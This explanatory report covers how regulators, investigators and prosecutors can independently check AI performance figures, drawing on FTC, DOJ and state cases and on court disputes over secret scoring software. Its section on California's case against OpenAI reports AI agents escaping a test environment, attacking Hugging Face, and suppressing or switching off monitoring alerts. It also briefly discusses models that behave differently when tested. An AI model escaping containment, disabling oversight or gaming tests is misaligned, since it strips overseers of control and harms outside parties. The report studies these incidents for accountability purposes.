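# Independent Verification of AI Metrics for Regulators, Investigators and Prosecutors

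## What does it mean for outsiders to be able to check an AI metric?

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe them with numbers. For example, they may tell a hospital that a program finds 95% of tumours on a scan, an employer that a hiring tool selects men and women at nearly equal rates, or a government how much computing power went into training their newest model. Each of these numbers is a metric, a figure said to describe an AI system or its effects. A metric is independently verifiable if someone outside the company's control can confirm or refute it without trusting the company's word.

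Many metrics come from tests. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that the tasks often stand in for real-world use. An audit is broader than an evaluation or a benchmark. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The paper reserves the word "verification" for confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model).

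However, people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington. An official who reads that a product "passed an independent audit" therefore can't tell whether anyone tested it.

### The checkers and their legal tools

Regulators decide whether a product may enter or stay on the market. They sometimes delegate the examination. In the European Union, for example, certain high-risk AI systems must go before a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state designates (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Civil investigators, such as lawyers in a state attorney general's consumer-protection office, look for breaches of law that lead to fines, compensation or court orders. Criminal prosecutors pursue offences such as fraud,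 for which people can go to prison. Courts seldom measure anything themselves. Judges and juries weigh the parties' measurements and listen to the experts who defend them.

Outside researchers, such as academics, non-profit groups and journalists, cannot compel disclosure, so they work with public records, products on sale and whatever a company agrees to show them. This limited access can still produce important findings. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica, which examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour (the developer disputed the finding). Bogen judges a checker's independence by who chooses the systems, sets the questions and controls publication of the findings. By that measure, a researcher who bought the product like any other customer may be more independent than a paid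 assessor with far better access.

Officials with legal powers can get evidence in two main ways, through subpoenas and through discovery. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over evidence. In US federal civil cases, a discovery request must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the cost of meeting it must be proportionate to the needs of the case.

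The burden of proof determines who has to prove a claim. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes it as covering raising an issue, producing evidence on it and persuading the judge or jury. The standard of proof is how firmly they must be persuaded. Most civil claims in the United States need a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that courts don't express as a percentage. So the same measurement can be enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction. For example, if an outside test leaves a one-in-five chance that the company's figure was right, a civil court might accept the test as proof that the figure was wrong, but a criminal court should not convict on it.

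### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when outsiders cannot understand or inspect it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes three sources of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: a mismatch between machine calculation and human reasoning, deliberate concealment, and technical illiteracy. In practice they occur together, but each needs its own remedy.

Most people who call AI a "black box" are referring to its complexity. Engineers train a modern AI system on examples instead of writing its rules line by line, and the training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs are good enough. The developers can print out every one of those numbers and still be unable to say in ordinary terms why the system refused a particular loan. Research into explaining AI decisions helps with some of this. The other remedy is testing, since a checker can count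 how often a system errs without knowing why.

Secrecy is the owner's choice. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the two reasons owners usually give for it. The first is to protect trade secrets, since a rival who sees the design can copy it without paying for the research. The second is to prevent gaming, since an applicant who knows the scoring rule can tailor an application to it, which wastes effort and makes the score less informative. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both harms can be real, but point out that an owner who cites them may be hiding bias or shoddy work, and that outsiders cannot tell from the owner's claim alone.

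They propose disclosure in stages, tailored to the audience. The owner first discloses error rates and how outcomes are distributed across social groups, which reveal little that would help competitors or people trying to game the system. A bad pattern, such as much higher error rates for one group, then creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the owner must rebut to avoid it. This is a sensible way to avoid an all-or-nothing dispute over source code. Its weakness is that the initial error rates are themselves metrics, so if the owner calculates them, someone else has to be able to check them.

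The people checking a metric may lack the expertise to understand the documents, even when they have access to them and the system is fairly simple. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) observes that governments and judges can address this by using experts. They need those experts early. Cen and colleagues note that expertise also affects whether a party can frame a targeted request in discovery, and a prosecutor who has never heard of evaluation logs will not ask for them.

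It is easy to apply the wrong remedy. A court order that gives a model's internal numbers to an office without an engineer ends the secrecy but does not help the office understand them. Explanation software will not help much if the model's owner does not want to explain it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) recommends such tools when the obstacle is the model's complexity or people's technical illiteracy, but concedes that intentional secrecy is harder to solve and that a solution may not always be desirable.

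### How much of the system a checker sees

Specialists describe a checker's access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the checker can send inputs and read the outputs, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds some further information, most commonly the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, which show how close it came to a different answer. White-box access lets the checker examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), and usually train the model further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define the levels in roughly this way in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat them as parts of one continuous scale in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But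 How Much?*.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even full "white-box" access to a model does not typically include the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to a model's code, documentation, data, deployment details and the findings of the company's own tests. This material may be more useful than the weights to someone investigating a false claim, because it can show what the company knew.

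The word "grey-box" has a second meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and records of a system in use, but not to the model's internals. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which rents the underlying model, can trace the logs and replay parts of the system but cannot look inside the model. The model's maker can examine whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause with much less confidence. Anyone who meets "grey-box" in a contract or an expert's report should ask which meaning the writer intended.

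### Four degrees of checking

Access describes what a checker can see. Checks also differ in depth, and a hypothetical product can illustrate the four levels. A company sells clinics a program that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones for a nurse. The company says in its brochure that the program flags 98% of urgent messages.

**The company reports the number.** Outsiders who have only the brochure can catch a claim that contradicts itself or another public fact. If the brochure adds that the test contained 30 urgent messages, the figure is impossible, because 29 out of 30 is 96.7% and 30 out of 30 is 100%. They can't catch a false number that is consistent with everything else they can see. The published number is still somewhat useful to an investigator, because it commits the company to a statement.

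**An outsider inspects the records.** The files hold the test messages, the program's answer to each one and the staff's e-mails about the results. They show that the program flagged 940 of 1,000 urgent messages, and that someone later removed 41 of the 60 misses as "unclear", which raised the score from 94% to 98%. Inspection catches this, as well as arithmetic errors and running a test several times and publishing the best run. It can miss a competent forgery, or genuine records of a version that the company never sold.

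**An outsider re-runs the company's test.** The checker puts the same messages through the program and counts again. This exposes invented results, and also faults in the company's scoring software if the checker does the scoring afresh. It assumes that the checker has the product that clinics use, not a copy prepared for the check. A re-run doesn't reveal defects in the test itself. An honest re-run would still give 98% if the company had counted a message as urgent only when it mentioned chest pain, or if the developers had trained the program on the test messages. Bengio and colleagues call the second problem data contamination, and it inflates scores.

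**An outsider measures the quantity with a new test.** The checker collects fresh messages from clinics with no tie to the company, asks nurses who have not seen the program's answers to mark the urgent ones, and runs the product as sold. Suppose it flags 324 of 400 urgent messages, or 81%. The new test avoids the contamination and the narrow definition of "urgent" that could make the company's claim look true. A result closer to the claim would need more caution, because a program that flags 98% of urgent messages will, by chance, miss five or more in a sample of 100 about one time in twenty. The company can also reply that the nurses had a different idea of urgency. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures what its makers say it measures.

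The new test is the strongest check on the number, but it does not replace the others, because a result of 81% does not show that anybody lied. To prove fraud, a prosecutor has to show what people at the company knew, and the struck-out messages and e-mails are better evidence of that than any new measurement.

Financial auditors use a similar scale. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of American listed companies. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, questioning company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about a relevant claim. Auditors also inspect documents, recalculate figures and independently repeat the company's procedures, and the standard ranks evidence they obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly. Financial auditing has had such rules for decades, but Verma and colleagues find that AI auditing still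 lacks standard tools and metrics.

Some metrics do not allow all four degrees of checking. A checker with black-box access and suitable messages can measure how often the clinics' program fails, but cannot work out a model's training compute by counting its right and wrong answers. Checking training compute requires the company's records or access to the machines that trained the model.

### Explaining a system and verifying its results

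None of the four degrees requires the checker to understand how the program works. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, officials can responsibly approve a system before anyone has explained how it produces its outputs. According to the paper, such an explanation can help officials judge whether a particular use of the system has proper limits, monitoring and someone to answer for it, but cannot settle that question.

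Their main comparison is with surgeons. Medical boards rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results and the power to withdraw a licence, without any theory of what goes on in a surgeon's brain. The comparison holds for the kind of evidence involved, but it makes AI seem a little easier to check than it is. Unlike a surgeon, an AI system can change overnight, because a company can replace the model with a software update. A check on the old version may then be worthless.

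An opaque system can thus be verifiable for a narrow use. Even if nobody understands how a program writes mathematical proofs, proof-checking software can confirm each proof it produces. If an outsider had tested the clinics' program on messages from adults who write in English, it could be verifiable for that use but still unproven for parents writing about a baby. Konrad and colleagues insist on verifying narrow uses because AI ability varies even between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

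Transparency does not make a system fit for use. Anyone can read a rule that flags every message containing the word "pain", but that rule would miss many strokes. Knowing what is inside a model also does not guarantee control over what it does. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues (2026) that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's answers reflected it.

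The argument is weakest where a system might behave differently when someone is testing it. A check on outputs covers only the behaviour the test elicited, so a model that recognises tests could pass them all and act otherwise in ordinary use. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden objective behind such behaviour, but they still would not decide whether to put a system into use on the basis of that inspection alone.

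## Why do prosecutors and regulators need numbers they can check?

Officials who bring a case against an AI company must prove particular facts, which lawyers call the elements of the claim. They do not have to judge the company's system as a whole, so a metric matters only if it helps to prove or disprove one of those elements. Such cases commonly concern a false statement about performance, a harm the company should have foreseen, or a breach of a duty to report something or to keep people safe.

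In a false-claim case, the claim is often a number, so officials need a second number to compare with it. In a harm case, officials can use numbers to show what the company had reason to expect. For example, a company that has seen its software escape from a test environment twenty times can't easily say it didn't expect the twenty-first escape. In a duty case, they can use numbers to show how far the company fell short, for example by comparing how many incidents it knew about with how many it reported. One lawsuit can involve all three, as California's case against OpenAI does.

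### False claims about performance

The American software company Workado sold AI Content Detector, a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a piece of text. The company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, challenged the claim in April 2025, alleging that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text.

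The FTC also alleged a reason for the gap. Workado had advertised a detector trained on varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to the summary of the complaint in Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). A detector trained that way might score 98% on abstracts and still fail on blog posts. If so, the claim was deceptive because it was too broad, and a check that used only abstracts would have missed the problem.

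Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the product did "no better than a coin toss", as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. Whether that is fair depends on what was in the test. If half the texts were by people and half by machines, a coin would score about 50%. But Inside Global Tech reports that the tool did poorly on AI-generated text. If the test contained nothing else, 53% means that the tool missed 47 of every 100 machine-written texts. A buyer would still need to know how often it wrongly flags human writing, because a detector that catches half of the machine-written text and never flags human writing is far more useful than a coin.

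The case ended in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a trial. The FTC approved the final version on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. According to the FTC's announcement, Workado must stop advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as it claims. Because Workado now has to hold this evidence, the FTC does not have to measure the detector again each time the company changes its advertising.

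Anyone with a subscription could have tested Workado's detector by feeding it texts of known authorship and counting the errors. Customers of Nate, an online shopping app, could not tell whether a person or software had filled in the checkout form, because the purchase went through either way after they tapped "buy".

Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed purchases without human help, except in certain "edge cases". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with fraud in April 2025. According to its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million, based in part on his claims about the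 AI.

Nate tracked its own automation rate, so the prosecutors did not have to build a test of the app. They allege that Saniger knew the true rate, told employees to keep it secret and restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it. He allegedly justified the secrecy by calling the data a "trade secret". These allegations support two elements of the case, that the claim was false and that he knew it.

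The extreme figure also makes the case simpler, because no reasonable definition of AI covers hundreds of people typing in a call centre. If Nate had claimed 90% and achieved 60%, the lawyers would have had to argue over what counts as an automated purchase. That question could arise even in this case, because prosecutors say that in the autumn of 2021 Saniger had engineers build "bots" to handle some of the transactions, although he had repeatedly told people that Nate did not use them. A purchase by a simple scripted bot is automated, but it is not what the investors thought they were paying for, so a dashboard that counted such purchases would have overstated the AI's share.

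Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, filed a parallel civil action. The law presumes him innocent unless prosecutors prove the charges.

Texas had a harder number to deal with. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' care. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised two error rates for the software: it put "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents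 as fact. The two limits are the same number written in two ways.)

It is unclear what the rate counts. If it counts errors per summary, the 5.4 million summaries should contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If it counts errors per sentence, and a summary has 20 sentences, the same rate would allow more than a thousand. Someone also has to decide which errors are severe. Even then, testing a rate this low would take hundreds of thousands of summaries.

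The Texas attorney general concluded in 2024 that the advertised rate was "likely inaccurate" and that the company "may have violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, as the law firm Kelley Drye reports in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Neither phrase gives a different rate, so a hospital reading them would learn that Texas doubted the figure, but not whether the true rate was 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 50.

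The two sides settled through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the attorney general. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the Act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces said the settlement was not financial, according to Healthcare Dive. The company must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, but the state may end it after one if Pieces asks. In a statement to the HIPAA Journal, Pieces "vigorously" denied wrongdoing, stood by its hallucination rate and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The settlement will give future buyers better information, but it did not establish whether the old rate was true.

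### Foreseeable harm and broken duties: California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators have since worked out much of how the agents coordinated. After the attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in September, and on 30 September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He wanted more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they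 pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

Bonta was not satisfied with the replies and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes what OpenAI had handed over as "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

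The state sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state further alleges that OpenAI broke its own rules, including the call for continuous, robust monitoring in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

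According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Whether the gap proves deception depends on how people counted the incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary policy on which cases of misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) the company would disclose, and published six reports. A company that openly publishes selected cases has not claimed to publish them all. Before treating the 53 or more missing incidents as concealment, a court needs to know whether the 80 and the 27 count the same kind of event, and whether the public had reason to think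 that 27 was the total.

For proving foreseeability, the dates of the incidents matter more than the total. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. Ignoring a sign is worse than missing it, and investigators could tell which happened from a log of when each incident occurred and when staff learned of it. If most of the 80 incidents happened or were discovered only after July, they would be weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in July. They would still matter to a judge deciding whether the danger continues.

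The state has some evidence about monitoring that does not depend on a count of incidents. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That admission is damaging because the company had promised constant oversight. It also affects the count, since a company can only report the incidents it notices. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months afterwards. Boone (2026), describing the complaint in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI also reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The figure of 80 should therefore be read as a minimum. Courts can reasonably trust it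 as a minimum, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures to an investigator.

Boone reports that Bonta writes that "the true extent of the company's legal violations" is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations. Bonta is criticizing the company's conduct, but he is also conceding a gap in the state's case. California alleges its facts "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them. It will probably need discovery to get the incident records that the subpoena did not produce.

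OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

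The argument that OpenAI is being singled out may be right, but to show that it is no worse than its rivals, OpenAI would need the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. Eighty incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while eighty in ten million might compare well with other companies. OpenAI would also need rivals' figures that use the same definition of an incident. Without an outside check on all of these numbers, a judge would have to take several companies' word for them.

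The number of violations also affects how much the state can win. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it is suing two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. To enforce such an order, a judge would need a way to tell whether the company was losing control of its agents less often or just detecting fewer of the incidents.

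### Florida's criminal investigation

By the end of September 2026, Florida had not charged OpenAI with a crime, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had expanded an existing investigation to consider possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). He had also filed a civil lawsuit on 1 June against several OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General, 2026, *Complaint*). On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction, saying that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

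The civil case concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, not the escaped agents. Uthmeier accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If the warnings exist, memos and testimony from the people who wrote them could prove much of the accusation.

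Florida relied on other people's measurements to argue that ChatGPT is unreliable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes two of them. An international study by broadcasters found that AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors or misrepresented the news in around 45% of answers about world events. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It helps that both measurements come from outside OpenAI, but the first covers several chatbots, and mistakes about the news are a different problem from dangerous advice. The second does not show how often "yes" was the wrong answer. Such figures can support a civil claim that the company oversold its product's reliability, but they would do little to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI committed a crime.

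On 8 September, Uthmeier also proposed a new law that would impose criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he thinks existing law fits such crimes poorly, although he may consider it usable and want a clearer statute.

### When e-mails and witnesses are enough

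An experienced fraud prosecutor might doubt that any of this needs technical measurement. Prosecutors have long convicted executives with e-mails, former employees and bank records. Jurors understand an e-mail that says "don't tell the investors" much better than a confidence interval, and a technical metric lets the defence call its own expert to create doubt. The case against Saniger supports this view, because the contractors' invoices and a witness from the call centre could show that people were doing the work, whatever the dashboard displayed.

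This argument works well for deliberate lies but is much weaker when people at a company believe a wrong number. If Pieces sincerely trusts its hallucination rate, as it says it does, its e-mails will reflect that, and investigators could read all of them without learning whether the rate is right. The FTC Act does not require proof that a company meant to deceive, so an honest mistake can still break the law, but someone usually has to measure the product to prove the mistake.

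Prosecutors who have documents often still need a metric, and use the documents to find it, as with Nate's dashboard. They then have to show that the figure is genuine and explain what it counted. They are also fortunate to have it, because a company that never measures its failure rate leaves no record of it.

The table shows how much common legal theories depend on a technical metric.

| What officials allege | What they have to prove | Can they win without a technical metric? |
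|---|---|---|
| Fraud on investors or customers | Someone knowingly made a false statement that mattered | Often, if records or witnesses show that the person knew the truth |
| An unsupported advertising claim | The company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim | Yes, if its files hold no tests, or plainly unsuitable ones |
| A false performance figure, stated in good faith | The figure was wrong and likely to mislead buyers | Rarely, because the true figure is the point in dispute |
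| Discrimination through unequal results | The system selects one group much less often than another | No, because the claim is about rates |
| Foreseeable harm | The company had reason to expect the harm and took too little care | Sometimes, if staff gave clear warnings; not if the dispute is about how likely the harm was |
| Failure to report an incident | The company knew of an event that it had to report | Yes for one known event; no for a claim about how many it left out |
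| Failure to follow a safety policy | The company promised a practice and did not follow it | Yes if it skipped the practice altogether; seldom if the promise was "robust" monitoring |
| Failure to obey a subpoena | A valid order existed and the company did not comply | Yes |

The second row is the most useful to an official with a small budget. The official can prove that a company had no good evidence for "98% accurate" by examining its files, without paying for the test needed to prove that the true figure is 53%. The drawback is that the public doesn't learn how well the product works.

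E-mails are even less useful to regulators who decide whether a product may go on sale. A prosecutor can interview victims and read messages after the event, but before a launch there is no event to investigate. Internal documents may show that engineers are worried, but to decide whether the risk is small enough, a regulator needs an estimate of how often the system fails.

### What an unverifiable number costs an honest company

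Suppose the clinics' message-flagging program has a rival, and both companies advertise that their programs flag 98% of the messages they should. One company paid nurses to mark thousands of new messages and found that its program did flag 98%. The other made the number up, and its program flags 81%. A clinic that can't tell which claim is true has no reason to pay more for the better program, and if it has been misled before, it may buy neither. The honest company has paid for a careful test and gained no advantage, so it will be tempted to spend less on the next one.

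Mufarrige said of the federal case against Workado that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers. Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, said of the federal case involving Nate that deception of the kind alleged there "diverts capital from legitimate startups" and makes investors sceptical of real breakthroughs. Founders who falsely claim a trade secret to hide a bad number do similar harm, because they make investigators less willing to believe companies that have real trade secrets.

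Honest reporting can hurt a company even more when the metric is an incident count. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that barely looks, and if it reports them all, it will appear more dangerous. Prosecutors may then sue the more careful company. OpenAI is hardly blameless, since it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, but its complaint about being singled out points to a real problem. A shared definition of what counts as an incident, and an outside check on how thoroughly each company looks for incidents, would make it safer to report a high number.

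Pieces had the option of hiring an auditor to substantiate its hallucination rate. For a company sure of its figure, an audit is better than a denial in the press because hospitals would have an independent party's word for it. But an audit is expensive when the claimed rate is so low, and the company might have done better to advertise a higher rate that it could prove.

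## What can investigators compel, and what keeps evidence out of reach?

A court can order a company to hand over evidence about its AI system, but judges usually want the other side to explain first why it needs that evidence. Cen and colleagues studied disputes over access in 13 lawsuits and groups of lawsuits about AI and older automated systems. They describe a circular problem in which a party must show that it needs the evidence to get access, but cannot show this without access. They call the result the "privatization of proof" because a private company ends up controlling the proof.

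Job applicants suing Workday, which makes software for screening candidates, have to show that the software rejects some groups more often than others. Workday said it had no data evaluating the software for bias, and the court accepted this. The company withheld its internal audits as legally privileged. It also withheld the records of who applied and who got through, arguing that they belonged to the employers, although they were on Workday's servers. Workday did agree to produce some training data and descriptions of how the software works. Each refusal may be legally sound, but together they leave the applicants without the rejection rates they need.

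Many such claims stall or settle before trial. When courts did order disclosure, it often exposed clear flaws, and the case then settled. Cen and colleagues started from well-known cases, so their study is better evidence of how the circle works than of how often it decides a lawsuit.

### Seven things the company has

The study lists seven kinds of access that companies have and their challengers usually lack.

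| What the company has | What an outsider cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Models | Try new inputs and see what comes out |
| Data | Find out what the model learned from, or repeat the company's calculations |
| Documentation | Learn why developers made a choice and who approved it |
| Logs of the system in use | See how it treated real people |
| Expertise | Ask for the right records and answer the company's experts |
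| Compute | Run large tests or train a comparable model |
| Infrastructure, such as search and testing tools | Analyse the evidence in a reasonable time |

A gap in any row can defeat a case, though lawyers argue mostly about models and data. The Houston school district used a secret program called EVAAS to score teachers on their pupils' test results, then used the scores to decide whom to dismiss. When the teachers sued, their expert saw part of the source code but still could not reproduce the scores. The program calculated everyone's scores together, so checking one teacher's score required the data on all the others.

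Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud, and for almost two years no human took part in the decisions. Some of the accused sued the contractors who built it, but they could not use their expert witness, a specialist in algorithmic accountability. The judge excluded him because their lawyers had named him as a rebuttal witness, although his testimony was central to their own case. The most damaging evidence was an error rate that no claimant could have calculated from a single file. The state's Auditor General reviewed more than 22,000 of the program's fraud findings and found no actual fraud in 93% of them.

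### Secret code in DNA software

The longest-running dispute over access concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It outputs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the defendant contributed to the mixture, divided by its probability if the defendant did not. A ratio of a million is strong evidence for the prosecution. Nobody can check a particular ratio against the truth, because the contributors to a crime-scene sample are unknown.

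In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code to the defence, but the state's Court of Appeal overturned the order in 2015. The court reasoned that patents, published articles and the defence expert's own declaration already explained the method, and that her grasp of it "undercut" her claim to need the code. The ruling left the defence with very little room, because an expert who understood the method less well would have struggled to say what she wanted to look for.

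A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. Prosecutors relied on seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele's accuracy. Its developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of them, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. All seven predated the version of the program used in the case. The court held that the defence needed an independent look at the code before a judge could decide whether the evidence was reliable.

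The defence in *Pickett* had an advantage most defendants lack, because a federal judge in another case had already opened the code of a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). Reviewers found that FST left out some genetic locations that carried little information. Cen and colleagues note that FST's published method did not reveal this, and that the omission tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

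A shortcut that looks harmless can do this. Programs of this kind multiply the ratios from separate genetic locations. Suppose three locations give ratios of 10, 20 and 0.5, for a product of 100. The third location is weak evidence in the defendant's favor, and a program that skips it reports 200 instead. Both programs could accurately be described as multiplying the ratios, so that description would not reveal the omission.

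Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which a defendant sought TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. The three exceptions were a Virginia case, a federal case and *Pickett*. All three are fairly recent, and in each the defence could point to errors that reviewers had found in comparable software.

The 21 refusals represent far fewer than 21 independent judgments that the code was unnecessary, because courts often cite one another. The *Pickett* court called the earlier rulings a "house of cards" because they had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer. The cases are also too few to settle whether the legal standard for scientific evidence mattered, though Cen and colleagues conclude that it made little difference. Only four of the 24 proceedings fell under the *Daubert* standard, which directs judges to consider whether a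 method is testable and how often it errs, and one of those four ended in disclosure.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge use a risk score even though the way it was calculated was secret. The judge had consulted COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica examined, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how the program weighted its factors and which population it compared him with. The court held that he had enough information because he could check the facts about himself that went into the score, see the result and read the developer's public guide. It relied partly on a New York study of the tool's accuracy but acknowledged that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin. It required that future judges receive a written warning about these limits.

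A warning doesn't help a defendant who suspects his score is wrong. If COMPAS overstates the risk posed by people from his neighbourhood, he can't discover this from his own inputs and score, because he would need to see how the program scores many other people.

In *Chubbs*, *Pickett* and *Loomis*, the state relied on an opaque tool and the defendant wanted to check it. Officials who complain about secret metrics at AI companies have sometimes defended the same secrecy in their own cases. A prosecutor who plans to prove fraud with the output of a commercial AI tool should expect the defence to ask for its code, and should settle the terms of access before buying the tool.

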